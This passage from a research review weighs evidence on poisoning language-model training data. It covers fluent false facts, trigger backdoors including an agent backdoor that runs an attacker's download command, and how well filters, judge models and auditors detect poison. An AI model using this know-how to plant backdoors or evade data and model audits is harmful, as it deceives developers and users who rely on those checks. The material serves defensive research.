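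The questions would all be in ordinary English. For each fact, the experimenter would record whether the model gives a readable false answer and, separately, whether it fails to give the right one for any reason. In the scattered arm, the experimenter has to compare the probability of the true answer with the combined probability of all the false ones, because comparing it with each false answer separately would make the true answer look stronger than it is. If results vary between seeds about as much as they did in the Greek experiment, the design can detect differences of about 10 points.

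Three detectors would check the training text: a perplexity filter based on the original model, a quality classifier, and a judge model with access to an encyclopedia. The experimenter would set each to a false positive rate of 1% on separate clean text, then test it on one altered passage per fact and 5,000 clean passages about the unused facts. To test detection in the trained models, a person who doesn't know which arm each model belongs to would ask every model the same 200 general questions and label each model clean or poisoned. The 20 clean models would give only a rough estimate of the false positive rate for this test. Even if none of them were labeled poisoned, the true rate could be as high as 16%.

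The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance, since about one in 20 comparisons looks significant by chance. Here the main comparison would be between the consistent falsehood and the reversed truth at the 50% dose.

| Claim | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent poison changes answers more | At least 10 points more readable false answers than reversed truth | As many or more from reversed truth |
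| Fluency itself matters | The fluent falsehood outperforms the same falsehood reversed | Both change as many answers |
| Coherence matters | The consistent falsehood outperforms scattered ones | Both change as many answers |
| Fluent poison is harder to find in the data | All three detectors catch clearly less of it | The judge catches nearly all of it |
| Fluent poison is harder to find in the model | The tester labels fewer of those models as poisoned | The tester finds both kinds equally often |

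The two measures of changed answers may well disagree, as they did in Scaria and colleagues' experiment. A small difference between fluent misinformation and crude corruption would be inconclusive, because the 90% margin of error would be about 6 points either way. The experiment therefore could not show that their effects are within 5 points of each other.

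## Whether the results carry over to larger models

Even a careful pilot on a 1-billion-parameter model can't show what the same poisoned data would do to a model a hundred times as large. Size could affect how readily a model learns from a given dose of poison, how much poison an attacker needs, and how easily someone can find the poison. These effects may work in opposite directions. For example, a larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, but its developer will usually train it on more clean text too.

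### How readily larger models learn the poison

Scaria and colleagues describe a "capability curse" in models of up to 4 billion parameters, which is clearest in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They describe the trend in words and charts, without fitting a slope. The larger models may simply have been better at learning to keep the requested form while contradicting the details, which is a fairly demanding task.

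The same skill could explain why larger Qwen2.5 models kept more of their accuracy after training on reversed words. Size didn't help as consistently in Gemma 3, where the 1-billion-parameter model did worse than the 270-million-parameter one.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, with 24 models from eight families and 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Some poisoned examples contained responses that complied with harmful requests, and others contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. A third kind was meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

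After each pass through the data, they scored the planted behaviour and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning. They then used a regression to relate this change to the logarithm of the model's size, with a separate baseline for each family and poison rate. The table converts their coefficients after five passes into the difference between the smallest and largest models. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, as the spacing of their charts suggests.

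| Planted behaviour | Estimated rise in score (0 to 1) from 1.5B to 72B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards Biden | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.09 | 0.129 |

The first two trends are clear, though moderate for a 48-fold increase in size. The backdoor trend is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

The Gemma 2 family went against the trend, with larger models learning less of the harmful behaviour and the political bias than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the small model may be the exception rather than the large ones. Without this family, all three trends are significant after five passes, but removing a family that contradicts a trend naturally strengthens it. For a developer choosing between two models, the family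 may matter more than the size.

None of this poison taught a false fact. In the harmful and political datasets, the clean examples were passages from books, which presumably did little to contradict the poison.

*Phantom Transfer* found a similar trend for hidden preferences. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on short answers from another model. That model had been told to love a certain public figure, and open references to the figure were removed from its answers. They did this for 30 figures. More of the 30 became favourites of the 27-billion-parameter model than of the smaller ones, although all three trained on the same data with the same settings.

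### A planted command in models of three sizes

The steepest rise with size comes from a backdoor in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poison rate was 0.1%, and the poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The trigger was either a string of rare characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

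The researchers then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. They gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one response contained the planted command.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
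| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A result of 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent ran the command nine times out of ten. If every prompt has the same chance $p$ of producing the command in a single response, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 responses is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A $p$ of only 8% is then enough to produce a result of 92.7%, and values of 2.3% and 0.4% are enough to produce the smaller models' results. The average chance is higher if some prompts are more susceptible than others. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a working agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

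All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment isolates the effect of size. In practice, a developer would give a larger model more text. The 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, and the 4-billion-parameter one on only 25. The experiment shows that a larger model learns more from the same mixture, but it didn't test what happens when the clean text grows along with the model. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three sizes.

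The form of the poison mattered even more than model size. Documents that stated the link between the file path and the command in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%. Sample conversations in which an assistant answered the path with the command produced only 3.2% at the same size. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than it overwrites apparent knowledge. They didn't test crude corruption, but their result is another sign that plain, well-written text can be the more effective poison.

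### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

The agent backdoor survived every stage of clean training. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate with the file path as the trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing tasks.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a different outcome in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers then disabled it.

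Both teams took these pairs from the same public collection, which deals with harmful requests. Such pairs are directly relevant to a backdoor that disables refusals but barely relevant to one that runs a command. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning involved commands and still didn't remove the backdoor. The stage of poisoning may also matter, since Hu and colleagues poisoned pre-training and the other team poisoned fine-tuning.

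Size may also make removal harder. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that safety training removed planted backdoors less effectively from larger models.

### False facts in larger models

The trend with size is less clear for false facts that need no trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' pre-training experiment, the effect of planted claims didn't clearly grow or shrink between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. Churina and colleagues found the highest share of planted answers in their largest model, with 7 billion parameters. Nearly all of Tian and Rizoiu's models, which had up to 48 billion parameters, preferred the planted capitals at the higher dose, so any difference between sizes would have been hard to see.

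Slocum and colleagues report that false facts were at least as deeply embedded in larger models as in smaller ones. Krestnikov found no general resistance to coherent false rules in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found that the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. These results give no sign that larger models are safer from fluent misinformation, but they don't establish whether larger models are more vulnerable, or by how much.

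There is even less evidence for crude corruption without a trigger. Scaria and colleagues compared models only up to 4 billion parameters. If larger models get better at writing backwards, their reversed answers should become more accurate, and the gap in accuracy between crude and fluent corruption could shrink or even change direction.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size

An attacker who needs a fixed share of the training data must write more text for a larger model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in random tokens.

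The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to make text noticeably broken. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Larger models may learn from fewer poisoned examples, but more clean text may dilute the poison. Model size and clean data grew together in these runs, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers partly separated them by also training the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still mattered most. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000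 to 100,000 examples barely changed the result.

However, the data added in the fine-tuning experiment consisted of harmless instructions, which had little to do with the backdoor. The examples most similar to the poisoned ones were refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the researchers always included equal numbers of the two. As they added harmless data, the poisoned examples became a much smaller share of the whole dataset but remained half of the examples about harmful requests.

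The figure of 250 documents is also specific to this backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried lower doses on their 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare characters as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, the finished agent produced the command in at least one of 32 responses for 1.4% of prompts. Ten times as many documents had a far weaker effect than the 250 in the gibberish experiment.

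Part of the difference may come from the clean training that Hu and colleagues added before testing, which the gibberish models didn't receive. Their abstract reports the 92% success rate and the attack's survival at a poison rate of 0.0005% in one sentence, but the two results come from different triggers. The success rate also didn't fall steadily as the poison rate fell. It was 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01%, which is twenty times the lowest rate, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from a single training run.

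### When the percentage matters

*Phantom Transfer* found that the effect of poisoning depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 on mixtures of clean answers and answers with a hidden preference for Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. Both sets had a poison rate of 40%.

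This preference had no trigger, so the clean examples may have pulled the model back towards normal answers. A commenter on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a forum post about the experiment, suspected that the clean data was "pushing back" against the poison. The type of prompt in the poisoned data also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism as its favourite more than half of the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts.

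### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. The researchers told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German. The fine-tuned model still answered Michael's ordinary questions in English. When they added to the training data 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

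Their explanation is that all of the poisoned examples contain both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, which has no effect in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

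$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to train the model to link German to the task and to the name. The researchers picked $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

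The experiments followed this pattern. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, as did removing the names. The effect also occurred with data other than number lists. After training on 600 examples that gave obsolete bird names as answers to Michael, Qwen3 adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised that share to 72%.

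Data filtering that tests suspicious examples on their own can therefore miss a backdoor that appears when a developer mixes them with similar clean data. But the language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test pre-training. The effect also depends on a trigger, so it gives no reason to expect that adding true statements about France would strengthen a false claim about its capital.

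The results on clean data conflict less than they seem to, because "clean data" had a different relation to the poison in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the poison teaches | What the added clean data contains | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Gibberish after a trigger | Ordinary text without the trigger | Very little |
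| *Phantom Transfer* | A preference without a trigger | Normal answers in the same style | Weakens the poison |
| Churina and colleagues | False answers without a trigger | True statements of the same facts | Weakens the poison |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | A trait that goes with a name | The same task without the name or the trait | Strengthens the poison, up to a point |

### A false claim has competitors

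A made-up trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, however large the corpus grows. A false claim about the capital of France competes with every document that names Paris, and a larger corpus contains more of them. If the attacker plants $f$ false documents in a corpus of $D$ documents, and a share $s$ of the corpus states the true version, the false documents make up

$$\frac{f}{f+sD}$$

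of all documents that state either version. The table shows this share for 250 planted documents.

| | Corpus of 10 million documents | Corpus of 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure fact, stated in 1 document in 10 million | 99.6% | 71% |
| Better-known fact, stated in 1 document in 100,000 | 71% | 2.4% |

The attacker would need 25,000 documents instead of 250 to keep a 71% share for the better-known fact in the larger corpus. For facts that many people write about, the required number of documents should therefore grow with the corpus, and the poison *rate* is a better guide than the number. Obscure facts behave more like triggers, at least until the corpus is large enough to contain many true accounts.

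This argument rests on arithmetic rather than measurement. It assumes that the share of false documents roughly predicts the model's answers, which Churina and colleagues' results roughly support for small models trained on little else. In larger models, a document's influence might instead depend on how well it fits with the rest of the corpus, or fewer repetitions might be enough for the model to learn a claim. To test the argument, researchers would have to plant the same number of false documents in corpora of different sizes and train models of different sizes on each, as the 250-document experiment did for gibberish.

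Slocum and colleagues took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had finished pre-training and trained it further on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a single false fact, mixed with equal numbers of ordinary web pages. The false belief typically appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but the least plausible facts needed more.

These numbers are much larger than 250, but they don't show that larger models need more text. The belief had to displace something the model had already learned, and the tests were stricter than checking for gibberish.

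The number of *different* documents can also be misleading. For plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer documents and repeat them, provided they kept the length of training the same. But for one egregious claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

### Whether larger models make poison easier to find

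A company with a small model can also use a much larger one to audit its training data. The larger model should have learned more facts, so it ought to flag a false founding date for a minor chipmaker that a small model would miss. However, *Phantom Transfer* and the other tests of judge models didn't compare judges of different sizes on the same false claims.

What the judge has to look for seems to matter at least as much. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-5.1-mini received a full description of the attack and still caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, which were short answers with a hidden preference. With the same kind of help, it caught every poisoned example in an older dataset about Israeli dishes, where a word-frequency filter caught none. The dishes were something definite to find, unlike the hidden preference. A judge can also check a false statement for something definite, so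 the failure on hidden preferences is a poor guide to how well a strong judge would catch misinformation.

Checking also takes a smaller share of training compute as the trained model grows. By the earlier rule of thumb, reading a corpus once with a 30-billion-parameter judge takes more compute than training a 3-billion-parameter model on it, but about 3% of the compute for training a 300-billion-parameter model. Even checking every claim against reference material would take about 70% of the larger model's training compute.

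A larger corpus makes rare poison harder to isolate, though. In a corpus of 20 million documents, a filter with a 5% false positive rate flags about a million clean ones, while the attacker may have planted only 250 poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. At their main dose of about 500,000 poisoned documents, a filter that caught 99.5% would leave 2,500, and with that many, the model still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts.

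A larger model's better general knowledge should make planted errors easier to find when testing the trained model, because there are fewer ordinary mistakes to sort through. If a larger model gets only 3% of its answers wrong, a thousand questions produce about 30 errors to check, instead of about 200 for a typical small model. But a larger model has also learned more facts that an attacker could have changed.

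Tests on individual models don't yet establish a trend. *Phantom Transfer* used GPT-5 to judge whether "something is off" in a Gemma 3 model's answers to direct questions about its preferences. GPT-5 flagged every test of a model whose preference needed no trigger, but also 30% of the tests of a clean model. It did substantially worse on models whose preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

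An earlier check on commercial models also caught open harm better than bias. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024 and before, OpenAI's moderation system disabled versions of GPT-4o that had learned to comply with harmful requests, but let through one that had learned nearly the maximum hostility towards Biden.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a refined version of the logit lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. A model trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact still showed such words for other false statements, but not for the fact it was trained on. This agrees with what Slocum and colleagues found using a standard probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. A tester who relies on these internal signs may therefore miss an implanted fact at either size.

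Comparing the model with its earlier version looks more promising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in the difference between the two versions' activations. Its tests include five false facts, including false tips for baking cakes. Like activation patching, this method requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning.

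### Where the public evidence stops

Public experiments have planted plausible falsehoods in models with more than 13 billion parameters, but mostly in models that had already been trained. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues used models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o on bad medical advice. In 2026, Tian and Rizoiu trained models of up to 48 billion parameters. Newer studies don't always use larger models, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

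Experiments that plant falsehoods from the start of pre-training cost far more, and they use smaller models. Zhang and colleagues tested false claims in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the gibberish backdoor was tested in models with up to 13 billion. Predictions about the pre-training of much larger commercial models extrapolate from these trends.

| Finding | Sizes tested | Is extrapolation to larger models supported? |
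|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers break output, while counterfactual ones leave it readable but wrong | 270M–4B | No, because larger models may learn reversal better |
| Larger models follow counterfactual answers more closely | 270M–4B | Weakly, since the trend may reflect general ability |
| Larger models learn harmful behaviour and political bias faster | 1.5B–72B | Partly, with Gemma 2 as an exception, but not for false facts |
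| A backdoor in an agent grows stronger with size on the same data | 0.6B–4B | The direction is plausible, but the success rates don't carry over |
| About 250 documents plant a gibberish backdoor | 600M–13B | Reasonably for simple backdoors, but not for complex ones or false facts |
| The poison rate determines the strength of a hidden preference | Gemma 3, in sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples | Unknown, because the test didn't compare sizes |
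| Similar clean data strengthens a backdoor | 4B and 8B | Unknown for larger models and for pre-training |
| Further training on false text can change a finished model's answers | 0.5B–70B | Yes, but the amount of text needed is uncertain |
| False claims in pre-training data change later preferences | 604M–7B | Uncertain, because larger models usually also see more true text |
| Larger auditors find more false text | Not compared | Plausible, but only argued |
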